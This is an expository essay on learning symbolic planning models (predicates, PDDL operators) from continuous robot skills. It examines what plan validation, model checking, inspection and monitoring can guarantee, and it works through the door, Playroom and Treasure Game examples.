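# Learned symbolic abstractions of continuous control, and whether they make an agent's plans checkable

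## What a symbolic plan is, and what checking one can establish

A robot works with continuous quantities such as joint angles, motor torques, distances, and the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. Symbolic planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that goes back to the STRIPS planner of 1971, describes the world much more coarsely, as a short list of facts that are either true or false ("the door is closed", "the gripper holds the cup"). It also has rules for how each action changes the list. A program can use these rules to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and a second program or a person can check the sequence before the robot moves.

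For most of that history, engineers wrote the facts and rules by hand. More recently, robots have learned them by trying out their skills, recording what happens, and using the records to work out which facts matter and how each skill changes them. Researchers want this mainly because writing a model by hand for every robot and every kitchen takes too long. A symbolic plan also seems checkable because it lists its steps, whereas a neural network that turns camera images directly into motor commands produces no such list. It is less clear whether learned symbols make a robot's behavior checkable, because the check covers only the symbols, and the robot may still fail to open the physical door.

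### One robot and one door

Suppose a robot has to cross a room and open a door. Its *continuous state* is a long list of real numbers that gives a full low-level description of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. The robot has two *skills*, which are reusable controllers that each run for a few seconds. One drives up to the door and brings the gripper to the handle; the other turns the handle and pulls. Reinforcement learning researchers call a skill an option. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) defines an option by three parts: a policy that picks the motor commands, an initiation set (the states from which the option can run) and a termination condition that determines when it stops.

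A *predicate*, or symbol, is a named true-or-false property of the world. The examples here are DoorClosed, DoorUnlocked and AtHandle. These names are only labels, and a symbol gets its meaning from its *grounding*, which Konidaris and colleagues define as a test that the robot can run on its current continuous state, or equivalently the set of all states that pass the test. For this robot, AtHandle holds when the gripper is within 5 cm of the handle. The list of symbols that hold in a continuous state is its *abstract state*. Infinitely many continuous states share one abstract state, so the planner can ignore whether the gripper is 1 cm to the left of the handle or 3 cm above it. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis on robots whose behaviour people can verify, adds the condition that the details left out must not invalidate the reasoning.

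An *operator* is the symbolic rule for a skill. It lists the preconditions, which must hold before the skill starts, and the effects, the facts that become true or false once it ends. The usual notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, drew up for a planning competition in order to express the "physics" of a domain and nothing else, with no hints about how to solve it. It has lasted: *PDDL-ART* (2026), a system that learns symbolic models from demonstrations, still describes it as the standard formalism. The robot's two operators look like this:

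```
(:action reach-handle
   :parameters (?d - door)
   :effect (at-handle ?d))

(:action open-door
   :parameters (?d - door)
   :precondition (and (at-handle ?d)
                      (door-unlocked ?d)
                      (door-closed ?d))
   :effect (not (door-closed ?d)))
```

The question marks indicate variables, so one rule applies to every door in the building. Predicates and operators together form the *abstract model*, and an *abstract plan* is a sequence of operators that reaches the goal according to that model. *Refinement* turns the abstract plan into continuous actions that carry it out.

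In PDDL, any predicate that an operator's effects do not mention keeps its old value. So open-door also implies that the gripper will still be within 5 cm of the handle after the door has swung open.

### Stepping through the plan

At the start the door is closed and unlocked, and the goal is for DoorClosed to be false. The plan is reach-handle, then open-door. A plan checker keeps a list of true facts and treats any fact missing from the list as false. At each step, it checks whether all the operator's preconditions are on the list. If they are, it removes the facts the operator deletes and inserts those the operator adds: s′ = (s \ Del) ∪ Add. The checker does no searching and has no model of the geometry.

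| Step | Facts before | Preconditions | Facts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach-handle | DoorClosed, DoorUnlocked | none | AtHandle, DoorClosed, DoorUnlocked |
| open-door | AtHandle, DoorClosed, DoorUnlocked | all three on the list | AtHandle, DoorUnlocked |

DoorClosed is no longer in the list, so the goal holds and the plan is valid. A plan with only open-door would have failed at the first comparison, because AtHandle was not yet in the list.

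A computer can do this routinely once people agree on what a valid plan is. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, credit such an agreement, reached for the third International Planning Competition, with making their checker VAL possible. But the checker is itself a program and can be wrong. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found faulty plans that VAL accepted and correct inputs that crashed it. They wrote a replacement in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, with a machine-checked proof that the program implements its definition of validity. By their rough count, that definition takes 50 lines, compared with 224 in VAL. Somebody still has to spend an afternoon reading the 50 lines and agree that they define the right thing.

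### A valid plan that fails one time in five

Now add some numbers to the door. The reaching skill always stops within 5 cm of the handle, at a distance that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5 cm. The opening skill works only if the gripper starts within 4 cm; further out, the fingers close on air. AtHandle is true every single time the first skill finishes. The checker accepts the plan, and it is right to. The robot opens the door 80% of the time. (If the stopping points were spread evenly over a flat disc of radius 5 cm, the figure would be 64%, because the outer ring holds more of the area than its width suggests.)

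The logician Vladimir Lifschitz gave the exact conditions for the guarantee in 1987, and the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* contains a machine-checked version. Any plan the checker accepts will run to the end, and the final list of facts will be true, if the initial list is true of the actual starting state and every operator is sound. An operator is sound if, in any state where its preconditions hold, the action can run, the added facts become true, the deleted facts become false, and all other facts stay the same. Open-door is not sound, because with the gripper at 4.5 cm all its preconditions hold and the door stays shut. The theorem therefore does not apply, and checking inside the model cannot reveal that.

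For a learned model, every check therefore depends on three conditions. The groundings must classify continuous states correctly, the operators must predict correctly what the skills do, and the skills must keep behaving as they did when the robot collected its data. A worn gripper pad or a heavier door can break the third condition. Quartey makes much the same point about plans that software builds to be correct by construction, which are correct relative to the specification, the grounding and the action model.

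Treating the door failure as a grounding error and shrinking AtHandle to 4 cm fixes open-door but breaks reach-handle, whose predicted effect then fails to occur in 20% of runs. Changing the symbol's boundary only moves the failure from one operator to another. A better reaching skill would remove it, and a model with probabilities would at least represent it.

### Three further meanings of "checkable"

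A "checkable" plan may be one that can be validated in the model, verified by model checking, inspected by a person, or monitored during execution. These four checks catch different faults.

Model checking covers every behaviour of the model, whereas a plan checker covers a single plan. The door model has three symbols and therefore 2³ = 8 abstract states. If the door starts locked and closed, only two of the eight are reachable, because reach-handle can add AtHandle and after that nothing else changes. So no sequence of operators, however long, opens a locked door. Watching the robot could never establish this because, as Quartey notes, a run that has been safe so far cannot show that something will never happen. The proof covers only what is in the model, which leaves out, for example, a rotten latch that gives way under a hard pull.

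Inspection means a person reads the operators to find faults. The two rules above contain one that a careful reader would find in a minute or two. Reach-handle adds AtHandle for the new door but never deletes it for the old one, so a robot that visits door A and then door B is at both handles in the model. The plan "reach A, reach B, open A" is therefore valid under the model, but it will fail when the robot runs it.

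Readers can also tolerate a known fault for decades. In the best-known planning problem, a robot stacks blocks on a table, and the standard pickup rule requires only an empty gripper and nothing on top of the block. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016), in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, point out that this rule permits plans no robot could execute, because other objects may obstruct every path the arm could take to the block. They remark that the rule would be correct only if the robot were infinitely tall, or hung from an infinitely high ceiling, and picked things up by suction or magnet.

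Reading the PDDL text would also not reveal the 80% door, because the 5 cm figure appears only in the grounding. When the grounding is a learned classifier over camera images, there may be no figure to read. A sensible name such as AtHandle makes this worse, if anything, because readers assume the predicate means what its name suggests.

Monitoring compares the abstract states that the plan predicts with those the robot observes as it carries out the plan. Some systems also monitor while a skill is running. *Symskill* (2025), for example, gives each operator maintenance conditions, which are predicates that must hold throughout the execution. In the door example, monitoring catches the failure only after the pull. The gripper stops at 4.5 cm, AtHandle passes, the robot pulls, and DoorClosed is still true. The robot then plans again from its current abstract state, in which AtHandle, DoorUnlocked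 and DoorClosed all hold, and the shortest plan is open-door. If the failed pull left the gripper where it was, the robot will keep pulling at the air, even though each new plan is valid.

A monitor is also only as reliable as its evidence. Quartey observes that a command to close the gripper does not show that the gripper holds anything. The skills in the thesis output predicted symbols alongside their motor commands, but the thesis acknowledges that these are only predictions, with no independent measurement of whether the action worked.

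### Soundness, completeness and downward refinement

An abstract model is *sound* if executing any plan does what the model predicts, and *complete* if every plan that works in the world has a counterpart in the model. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) defines both terms formally. Here α(s) denotes the abstract state of a continuous state s. The model is sound if, at every step i of an abstract plan, the robot is in a state from which skill i succeeds, and it reaches a state sᵢ whose abstract state α(sᵢ) is exactly what the operator predicts from α(sᵢ₋₁). The model is complete if, whenever some sequence of skills reaches a goal, some abstract plan reaches that goal in the model.

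These definitions assume that a skill started from the same continuous state always ends in the same one. The door robot meets this assumption if exactly where it starts determines where it stops. For skills with real randomness, Konidaris and colleagues base their theory of which symbols planning needs on a worst-case test. Under this test, a skill can certainly follow another only if every state in which the earlier skill might stop lies inside the later one's initiation set. The door plan fails because a ball of radius 5 cm does not fit inside a ball of radius 4 cm.

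When the symbols are too coarse, soundness and completeness trade off against each other. Suppose AtHandle is redrawn at 4 cm in the door example, and an engineer deletes it from the effects of reach-handle because it comes true only four times in five. The model then contains no false prediction about reaching the handle, but it also contains no plan for opening the door, even though the robot can open it most of the time.

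The *downward refinement property* is about search and is easily confused with soundness. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, say it holds when, if a concrete solution exists, every abstract solution can be refined into a concrete one without going back to change the abstract plan. In the planners they studied, refinement meant inserting extra operators between the abstract steps, while in robotics it usually means choosing grasps, positions and paths. Suppose a room has two doors, one of them blocked by a crate that the abstract model has no symbol for. The plan through the blocked door is valid in the abstract model, but no motion carries it out, so the planner has to back up and try the other door. The property fails because a concrete solution exists, but the first abstract plan can't be refined into one.

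Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, later called the downward refinement property a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice". In their analysis they replaced it with a probability p that a given abstract solution can be refined one level down; the original property is the case p = 1. In their experiments, abstraction sped up the search only when most abstract solutions were refinable, and sometimes slowed it down when they were not. Yan, Mengdibayev and colleagues (2025), in *Using VLM Reasoning to Constrain Task and Motion Planning*, address the same problem in robotics, where task plans that appear valid may fail once the robot tries to find motions for them.

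Some researchers who learn their symbols deliberately give up downward refinability. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022) explains that learned abstractions typically lose critical geometric information. It requires only that an operator's prediction come true from *some* continuous state with some choice of the skill's parameters, whereas downward refinability requires it from *every* state in which the operator applies. Open-door meets the weaker standard because it works with the gripper at 2 cm. If the reaching skill accepts a target distance, the robot can set it to 2 cm and the plan will work. But something other than the symbols then has to choose the distance and test it, and the assurance comes from that test.

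### What a clean test record proves

The engineers have to run the skill and count the failures, because they aren't given the 4 cm figure. Suppose they try the opening skill n times, independently, from states in which AtHandle holds, and it never fails. If the true failure rate were above 1%, the chance of n clean trials would be below 0.99ⁿ. Getting that bound below one in a million takes n ≥ ln(10⁶) / −ln(0.99) ≈ 1,374.6, or 1,375 trials.

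This is a *PAC guarantee*, for "probably approximately correct". With confidence 1 − δ over the sampled data, the error is at most ε under the distribution that produced the samples. Here δ is 10⁻⁶ and ε is 1%, so a robot with a failure rate above 1% would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing the test. Reducing δ to 10⁻¹² only doubles the number of trials, but reducing ε to 0.1% with δ still at 10⁻⁶ would take 13,809 trials, about ten times as many.

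The count of 1,375 is also valid only if the engineers fixed the model before the trials began. If they use the same trials to pick one model out of many, a bad candidate may fit them by luck, and the standard correction multiplies the chance of this error by the number of candidates. With a million candidates, the required number of trials rises to 2,750. The bound that Yang and colleagues prove for learned operators includes such a factor. The chance of failure also grows with the length of the plan, since ten steps that each fail at most 1% of the time can together fail up to 10% of the time.

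All of this is manageable. The harder problem is that the bound holds only under the distribution that produced the samples. During testing, the robot might nearly always approach the handle from the front and stop close to it, so that only one trial in 2,000 begins in the outer ring between 4 and 5 cm, where the door never opens. The true failure rate is then 0.05%, and the robot has about an even chance of completing all 1,375 trials without a failure. The certified 1% bound is correct for those test conditions. Then someone moves a table, and the planner finds a route along the wall, from which the reaching skill always stops at 4.5 cm. AtHandle still holds and the plan is still valid, but the door fails to open every time.

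A planner makes this likely because it combines skills in orders nobody has tried. Two routes can reach the same abstract state but leave the robot in quite different continuous states. Srivastava and colleagues show in general that dropping details from a model can make the effect of an action depend on how the robot got there. The planner also chooses whatever route looks shortest in the model, including shortcuts that exist only because the model is wrong. The error in Yang and colleagues' bound is an average over the process that collected the data, so it has the same limit. Engineers should collect fresh trials along the routes the planner now chooses, but those trials change the model, which changes the plans and shifts the distribution again.

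## Symbols computed from exact sets of states: the Playroom

Sampled trials can't guarantee that a plan will work when the planner picks a route nobody tried. Engineers could check such a plan if they knew exactly which states each skill can start from and which it can stop in, because a fact about every state in a set holds however the robot reached that state. Konidaris and colleagues begin with this ideal case. They ask which symbols a robot needs to judge with certainty any plan made of its skills, and they compute those symbols from the skills instead of having a person choose them.

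### Which plans are certain to work

The *image* of a set of states X under a skill o is every state in which the robot might stop after running o from somewhere in X:

Im(X, o) = {s′ : P(s′ | s, o) > 0 for some s in X}

The image includes every outcome with non-zero probability, even a one-in-a-billion one. The *effect set* of a skill is the image of its whole initiation set, that is, every state in which the skill can stop.

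A plan consists of skills o₁, …, oₙ and a set Z of states from which the robot might begin. It is *feasible* if, in every possible run, the robot can start each skill when its turn comes. A feasible plan may still miss the goal, so Konidaris and colleagues treat the goal as one more skill that does nothing and can start only in goal states. A feasible plan that ends with this skill is certain to reach the goal.

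Let Z₀ = Z and Zⱼ = Im(Zⱼ₋₁, oⱼ). By their Theorem 1, the plan is feasible exactly when Zⱼ₋₁ lies inside the initiation set of oⱼ for every j from 1 to n.

This follows because, as long as the inclusions hold, Zⱼ contains exactly the states the robot might be in after j skills, by the definition of the image. If they all hold, the robot can start every skill whatever has happened before, so the plan is feasible. If the inclusion for oⱼ is the first to fail, Zⱼ₋₁ contains a state from which oⱼ cannot start, and some run with non-zero probability ends in that state, so the plan is not feasible.

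A symbol for each skill's initiation set (its precondition) and a way of computing images are therefore sufficient to judge any plan. They are also necessary for a test that has to work in every environment, because the theorem holds in both directions and any other correct test has to give the same answers. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2014) point out in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* that a shortcut might always agree with the test in a particular environment, for instance if each skill flips bits that show which skills can run next. But one can always construct another environment in which the shortcut is wrong.

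An agent's skills therefore determine which symbols it needs. *Symbol Acquisition for Task-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2013) gives the example of a robot in a plain room. If its skills drive it to the middle of each wall, it needs symbols such as AtLeftWall, but if they make it follow the walls until it reaches a corner, it needs symbols such as LowerLeftCorner instead.

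### When images are easy to compute

Initiation sets are easier to handle than images. A low-level model of a skill predicts what happens from one start state, but the image has to cover every start state in X, and X usually contains uncountably many. In the worst case, a skill sends each start state to its own arbitrary end state, and the shortest description of the image is an infinite list.

Many robot skills end in much the same states wherever they start, because they use feedback to steer toward a target and stop there. The *strong subgoal condition* holds when the image is the same from every set of start states, so that Im(X, o) always equals the effect set. The *weak subgoal condition* allows the images to differ, provided that replacing them with the effect set never changes the outcome of a test against any skill's initiation set. Suppose a skill moves a hand over a button, and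 the hand stops slightly left of center when it comes from the left. The strong condition fails because the stopping point depends on where the hand started. The weak condition still holds if the robot can press the button from either side of center.

Under either condition, the robot can judge a plan just by comparing each skill's effect set with the next skill's initiation set. For n skills there are n² possible comparisons. The robot can do them all in advance and draw a graph with an arrow from each skill to every skill that can certainly follow it. Two sets that only overlap get no arrow, for the same reason that the door plan failed. The robot can then discard the sets and search the graph for paths. However, this only works for goals that contain some skill's entire effect set. For example, a robot whose skill may stop anywhere in a doorway can't plan to stand in the left half of it.

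Some skills fail both conditions until someone splits them. "Walk through the door you are facing" leads to a different room from each door, but with five doors it can become five skills, each with its own initiation set and subgoal. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris, 2024) proves that a model with finitely many abstract states can predict the exact distribution of the skills' outcomes if and only if the skills, after any such splitting, satisfy a probabilistic version of the strong condition. In an exact model, all start states that share an abstract state must lead to the same distribution of outcomes, so each abstract state defines one piece of the skill with a fixed subgoal. Conversely, if the outcome never depends on the start state, the abstract state only has to record which of the n skills can run, and there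 are at most 2ⁿ combinations.

"Drive forward one metre" can't pass that test because each starting position leads to a different end position, so no finite number of pieces is enough. It may still satisfy the weak condition if no later skill depends on exactly where the robot stopped.

If neither condition holds and the engineers use effect sets anyway, they are doing what Konidaris and colleagues described in 2014 as "artificially enlarging the image". This mistake is safe because the true image always lies inside the effect set, so whenever the effect set fits inside the next initiation set, the image does too. The robot will reject some plans that would have worked, but as long as the sets are exact, it won't accept one that can fail.

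### Writing PDDL for the Playroom

The Playroom is a simulated room that reinforcement learning researchers had already used as a test problem. The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker. The room also contains a monkey and five objects, which are a light switch, a bell, a ball, a green button that starts music and a red button that stops it. Of the agent's 20 skills, 15 move the eye, hand or marker over one of the objects, and the other five interact with an object. The agent can interact with an object only when its hand and eye are over it, and the buttons and the bell also require the light to be on. If the marker is on the bell when the agent interacts with the ball, the ball flies at the bell and rings it. If this happens in the dark with the music playing, the monkey cries out.

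The agent's continuous state has 33 dimensions: the horizontal and vertical distances between each effector and each object (30 numbers), the light level, the music volume, and whether the monkey has cried out.

No skill here controls the whole state, because moving the hand does nothing to the music. Konidaris and colleagues therefore give each skill a *mask*, the list of state variables that it changes. To compute an image, they first *project* the masked variables out of the current set, which means dropping every restriction on them, and then apply the restrictions from the effect set:

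Im(X, o) = Effect(o) ∩ Project(X, mask(o))

Suppose the robot is in some state where the light and music are off and its hand is over the ball, and it then moves the hand to the green button. The mask covers all ten hand distances, so projection leaves only "light off, music off". The effect set adds that the hand is within 0.05 units of the green button in both directions. The weak and strong conditions stay the same, except that this combined set replaces the effect set alone.

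When the light is on, moving the eye changes the light level that the agent observes, but when the light is off, the level stays at zero. Konidaris and colleagues therefore split each eye skill into two versions with different masks. If a single mask always included the light level, every eye movement would remove from the model the fact that the light was off.

The program computes the rest. It groups the state variables into *factors*, where two variables belong to the same factor if exactly the same skills change them. The Playroom has six factors: one for each of the three effectors, containing its distances, and one each for the light, the music and the monkey.

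The program then creates one symbol per factor wherever an effect set restricts each factor separately. Some effects can't be separated this way. If a skill puts a cup on a saucer that could be anywhere on a table, the cup's position depends on the saucer's. Moving the cup afterwards leaves only the weaker fact that the saucer is on the table, and the program needs another symbol for that. With k factors that depend on each other, it may need a symbol for every subset of them, about 2ᵏ in all. Every effect in the Playroom can be separated, and the program produced 20 symbols, 15 of them for an effector being over an object.

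The program then writes the operators. A skill makes the symbols for its effect set true. It makes a symbol false if all of that symbol's variables lie inside the skill's mask. If only some of them do, it replaces the symbol with the weaker projected one. Moving the hand to the red button therefore automatically deletes "hand over green button". The handwritten rule for reaching door handles lacked this kind of deletion. To find the preconditions, the program tries combinations of symbols, intersects their groundings, and keeps each combination whose intersection fits inside the skill's initiation set. This search can become very large, and the PDDL can be exponentially larger than the list of skills. For the Playroom, the whole conversion took about half a second.

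The output isn't very readable. The operator for the green button requires symbol1, symbol2 and symbol3, makes symbol17 true and makes symbol18 false. To learn that symbol17 means a music volume between 0.3 and 1.0, a person has to look up its grounding, which in this case is a small decision tree. Readers used to ordinary PDDL may also misread false symbols. An abstract state stands for the intersection of the groundings of its true symbols, and false symbols don't constrain it. So if symbol17 is false, the music may still be playing; symbol18 represents silence.

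Konidaris and colleagues prove that if every skill satisfies the strong condition, the abstract state predicted after a plan represents exactly the set of states the robot could be in. This is their version of soundness. Under the weak condition, they prove a weaker property called *suitability*. A suitable model always correctly predicts whether a skill can run next, but its abstract states may represent sets that are too large. The Playroom model is suitable but not sound, because the hand's exact stopping place depends on where it came from. The model can therefore be used to check whether a plan will work, but not to predict exactly where the hand will be.

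### Guaranteed plans in three milliseconds

Konidaris and colleagues gave the PDDL to FF, a standard planner, and compared it with a simple breadth-first search that manipulated the grounding sets directly.

| Goal | Steps in plan | FF on the PDDL | Search on the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 3 | 4 nodes, 1.99 ms | 199 nodes, 1.35 s |
| Music on | 6 | 9 nodes, 2.30 ms | 362 nodes, 2.12 s |
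| Monkey cries | 13 | 30 nodes, 2.77 ms | 667 nodes, 3.15 s |

The longest plan takes six steps to turn on the light and then the music, three to go back and turn the light off, one to put the marker on the bell, and three to bring the eye and hand to the ball and throw it. Part of FF's thousandfold lead comes from its better search strategy. Konidaris and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their own planner naive.

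The speed is less impressive than the guarantee that each plan works with probability 1 from every state in which the light and music are off and the monkey is silent, for every random arrangement of the objects. Konidaris and colleagues knew of no sampling-based planner that offered a similar guarantee.

But they wrote the initiation sets, effect sets and masks by hand, for a simulator whose rules they knew. They also took it as background knowledge that the skills satisfy the weak condition once split. The program derived the symbols and the PDDL from these inputs without learning anything from experience.

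### What happens when the sets are learned

So they tried learning the sets. They ran skills at random in freshly arranged rooms and gathered 5,000 positive and negative examples for each skill's initiation set and effect set. For the effect sets, states where a skill stopped were positive examples and states it passed through on the way were negative. They then used a standard algorithm to fit decision trees to the examples.

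Konidaris and colleagues conclude that sets learned as trees are unsuitable for building a symbolic model, even though the trees look accurate. For example, the tree for moving the marker over the red button puts the horizontal limits at −0.050127 and 0.049962, where the true values are −0.05 and 0.05.

This happens because a movement skill in the Playroom stops within 0.05 units of its object, and interacting works within the same distance. The true effect set therefore exactly fills the space that the initiation set allows, leaving no margin for error. In the learned tree for pressing the green button, the hand's upper horizontal limit is 0.045947. The hand can stop at 0.05, so the effect set extends past this limit, the subset test fails, and the planner rules out pressing the button after moving the hand there. If the hand's stopping points are spread evenly, as the 2014 paper describes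 them, only about 4% fall beyond the limit, and the button works from those too. Even with a perfect initiation set, the test would fail if the hand's effect set had the same error as the marker tree, which extends 0.000127 too far on the left side.

Collecting more data makes the errors smaller, but where two boundaries coincide, only the direction of an error matters. Pressing the green button involves eight such boundaries, four for the hand and four for the eye. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of all eight being harmless would be 1 in 256.

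Konidaris and colleagues name three causes. Sets treat every possible outcome as equally likely, so a few states at the edge count as much as all the states in the middle. The planner treats the learned sets as exactly right, despite the uncertainty about them. It also accepts only plans that work with probability 1, so it rejects a plan with a 96% chance of success, as estimated from the learned sets, just as it rejects one that can never work. Their remedy is to replace the sets with probability distributions.

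### Errors that let bad plans through

They report that the planner rejects good plans as a result, which is easy to notice because it returns no plan. Errors in the other direction are worse for anyone relying on the check. If a learned initiation set is too large or a learned effect set is too small, a plan that will fail can pass the subset test, and the planner will certify it as certain to succeed.

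The learned tree for the green button contains errors of this kind too. It allows the hand to be up to 0.118 units away vertically and the eye up to 0.076 horizontally, when the real limit for both is 0.05. Presumably random play seldom left the hand just outside the limit while the light was on and the eye was in place, so the algorithm had few examples for locating the boundary. This does no harm with the Playroom's own skills, because none of them aims for a position between the real and learned limits. But if somebody added a skill that parks the hand 0.1 units above the button, a plan that used it before pressing the button would pass the test, and the button would do nothing.

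Effect sets are too small when a skill has an outcome so rare that it never appears in the 5,000 examples. A mask can be wrong for the same reason. If the hand occasionally knocks the marker off the bell and the mask doesn't include the marker, the model will still list "marker over bell" as true.

An engineer can guard against all this by enlarging the effect sets and masks and shrinking the initiation sets. In the Playroom, doing so would rule out nearly every useful plan because there is no margin for error to give up. The skills themselves have to provide that margin. Konidaris and colleagues recommended in 2013 that skills be shaped like funnels, with a large initiation set and a compact image. Reinforcement learning researchers have since built the same caution into how skills are learned. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes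 skill chaining, in which the agent trains each new skill to end where an existing one can start. The agent will try a skill from states where it is unsure the skill will work, which also brings in new data. But when it chooses where a new skill should end, it counts only states from which it is confident the next one will work. Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues, in *Robustly Learning Composable Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, represent each initiation set with a pessimistic and an optimistic classifier for this purpose.

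Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, instead fit the later skill to the earlier one. For a simulated robot arm, they ran the finished reaching skill 500 times, saved the full state at the end of each successful run, and trained the grasping skill from those states. They stopped training a skill once it had succeeded in at least 95% of test runs at three evaluations in a row. In their other task, crossing rooms on a grid, a person wrote the plan for each layout, and the agent reached the goal only 55.5% of the time on layouts not used in training. An exact subset test returns only yes or no, so it can't express a success rate like 95% or 55.5%.

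## Symbols as probability distributions: the Treasure Game and a mobile robot

In the Playroom, a 0.004-unit error in a learned boundary made the planner reject a plan that would have worked. *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2015) replaced the strict subset test with a calculation of how likely the plan is to work. Konidaris and colleagues (2018) also applied the method to a physical robot, which learned its symbols and rules from its own runs.

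### From sets to probabilities

The set of states where a skill may stop becomes a probability distribution over states, which gives likely stopping points more weight than rare ones. A symbol now names such a distribution. The initiation set I_o of a skill o becomes a *probabilistic classifier*, a function that takes a state s and returns the probability P(s ∈ I_o) that the skill can run from s. The skill either can or can't run from s, so a value such as 0.7 expresses the robot's uncertainty about a state it has not tried.

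If the robot's state comes from a distribution Z, the chance that the skill can run is the average of the classifier over Z. For the door robot, Z is spread evenly from 0 to 5 cm and the pull works up to 4 cm, so the average is 0.8. If the learned classifier is blurred, falling steadily from 1 at 3.5 cm to 0 at 4.5 cm, the average is still 0.8. A small error at the boundary now causes at most a small error in the estimated probability.

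To judge the next skill, the robot needs to know where the last one left it. The *probabilistic image* gives the probability of ending in each state s′:

Image(Z, o)(s′) = ∫ P(s′ | s, o) P(s ∈ I_o) Z(s) ds / ∫ P(s ∈ I_o) Z(s) ds

The top line weights each start state by the chance that the skill can run from it, then follows the skill to its end. The bottom line rescales the result so the probabilities add to 1. The image therefore describes where the robot will be, given that the skill ran.

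Theorem 3 of the 2018 paper puts the two together. Let Z₀ = Z and Zⱼ = Image(Zⱼ₋₁, oⱼ). The probability that the robot can run every skill in the plan o₁, …, oₙ is

∏ⱼ₌₁ⁿ ∫ P(s ∈ I_oⱼ) Zⱼ₋₁(s) ds

The first factor is the chance that o₁ can run, the second is the chance that o₂ can run given that o₁ did, and so on. Each image takes the earlier steps into account, so the product doesn't assume that the steps are independent. The goal is again treated as a last skill. The theorem establishes that classifiers and images are sufficient for this calculation but, unlike Theorem 1, not that they are necessary.

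Using one number for both chance and ignorance can make the estimate of a plan's success wrong. Suppose the robot has never pulled a handle from the left, and its classifier gives that pull a 90% chance of working. For a plan that opens two doors from the left, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. But if the pull works from the left at all, it works on both doors, so the right answer is 90% and the formula is too cautious. With retries, the error makes the planner too confident. If it treats each attempt as an independent 90% chance, it calculates a 0.1% probability of three failures in a row, when the true figure is 10%.

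Konidaris and colleagues say the distribution does "triple duty" because it covers randomness in the world, learning errors and details lost in abstraction. They consider this an advantage because the robot can allow for being wrong when it plans. But someone checking the plan would want to tell the three apart, because retrying a skill helps if it failed by chance but not if it never works from that position.

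### When distributions can be multiplied

Exact images are as hard to compute as they were for sets. The program therefore uses a fixed effect distribution for each skill wherever the probabilistic versions of the subgoal conditions allow it. For a skill that changes only the variables in its mask, the image becomes

Image(X, o) = Effect(o) × X_r

where X_r is the distribution X with the masked variables integrated out. Multiplying the two assumes that, after the skill has run, the variables it changed are statistically independent of those it left alone. An abstract state relies on the same assumption, because its grounding is the product of the groundings of all its true symbols.

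A made-up case shows how this can fail. A robot's hand stops within 2 cm of a button when the light is on, but 3 to 5 cm away when it is off, and the light is on half the time. The model stores a 50% chance that the hand ends up close and a 50% chance that the light is on, and multiplies them. It therefore gives a 25% chance to "hand close, light on", which happens 50% of the time, and a 25% chance to "hand close, light off", which never happens. A plan that needs the hand close while the light is off looks unlikely to work but worth trying, even though it will always fail.

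The fix is to split the skill into two versions, one for when the light is on and one for when it is off, each with its own effect distribution, so that the hand's position no longer depends on the light within either version. A person did this for the Playroom, but a robot that learns from data has to discover the splits itself, which Konidaris and colleagues call "a major challenge".

### Learning the rules of the Treasure Game

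The Treasure Game is a video game, 528 pixels square, with ladders, ledges, doors and two handles that open and close some of the doors. The agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door, take the treasure and return to the ladder where it started. Nine numbers describe the state: the positions of the agent, key and treasure, the angles of the handles, and whether the lock is locked. The agent has nine skills, such as going left until something stops it, climbing a ladder, or jumping. Some are unreliable, because a handle moves all the way over only 80% of the time and a jump can miss its ledge.

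The agent ran 100 randomly chosen skills in a row and repeated this 40 times, which gave 4,000 runs. It recorded which skills could start in each state it saw, and where each run began and ended. From there the program worked in stages:

1. It sorted each skill's runs by which variables changed, and then grouped runs that ended in similar states with a standard clustering algorithm. Where two groups had started from much the same states, it merged them into one skill with several possible outcomes. The nine skills became 39.
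2. For each of the 39, it trained a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, to estimate the probability that the skill can start from a given state.
3. It estimated each effect distribution by kernel density estimation, which puts a small smooth bump on every recorded end state and adds the bumps up. After merging near-duplicates it had 30 symbols.
4. It tried combinations of symbols as preconditions. For each combination it drew 100 sample states and used the classifier to estimate how likely the skill was to run from them. It dropped rules below 5% and treated those above 95% as certain.

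The result was 345 rules in PPDDL, the probabilistic version of PDDL. PPDDL allows an operator to have uncertain outcomes but not uncertain preconditions, so the program added an artificial fact called notfailed, which starts out true and which every operator requires. If a skill has a 30% chance of being unable to start, its operator deletes notfailed with probability 0.3. Once notfailed is deleted, no operator in the model applies.

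An off-the-shelf planner could then find plans using only the PPDDL description. It took 35 milliseconds to plan how to get the key, which requires at least 14 skills, 64 milliseconds for the treasure, which requires at least 26, and 181 milliseconds for the whole game, which requires at least 42. Those 42 skills correspond to about 3,800 low-level moves.

The program estimated that a handle moves all the way over with probability 0.795, close to the 0.8 set by the game's rules. For one jump from a concrete block, it found a 53% chance of landing on the ledge and a 47% chance of dropping to the floor.

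Other rules describe situations that can't occur. All the data from the very top of the screen came from the one open cell there, where the agent can always climb down a ladder. The classifier therefore relied on height and almost ignored horizontal position, so the program wrote rules for climbing down from places that are solid concrete. Such rules were possible because the program treats the agent's horizontal and vertical positions as separate factors, with ten symbols for one and nine for the other. The resulting 90 combinations include positions where the agent can't fit.

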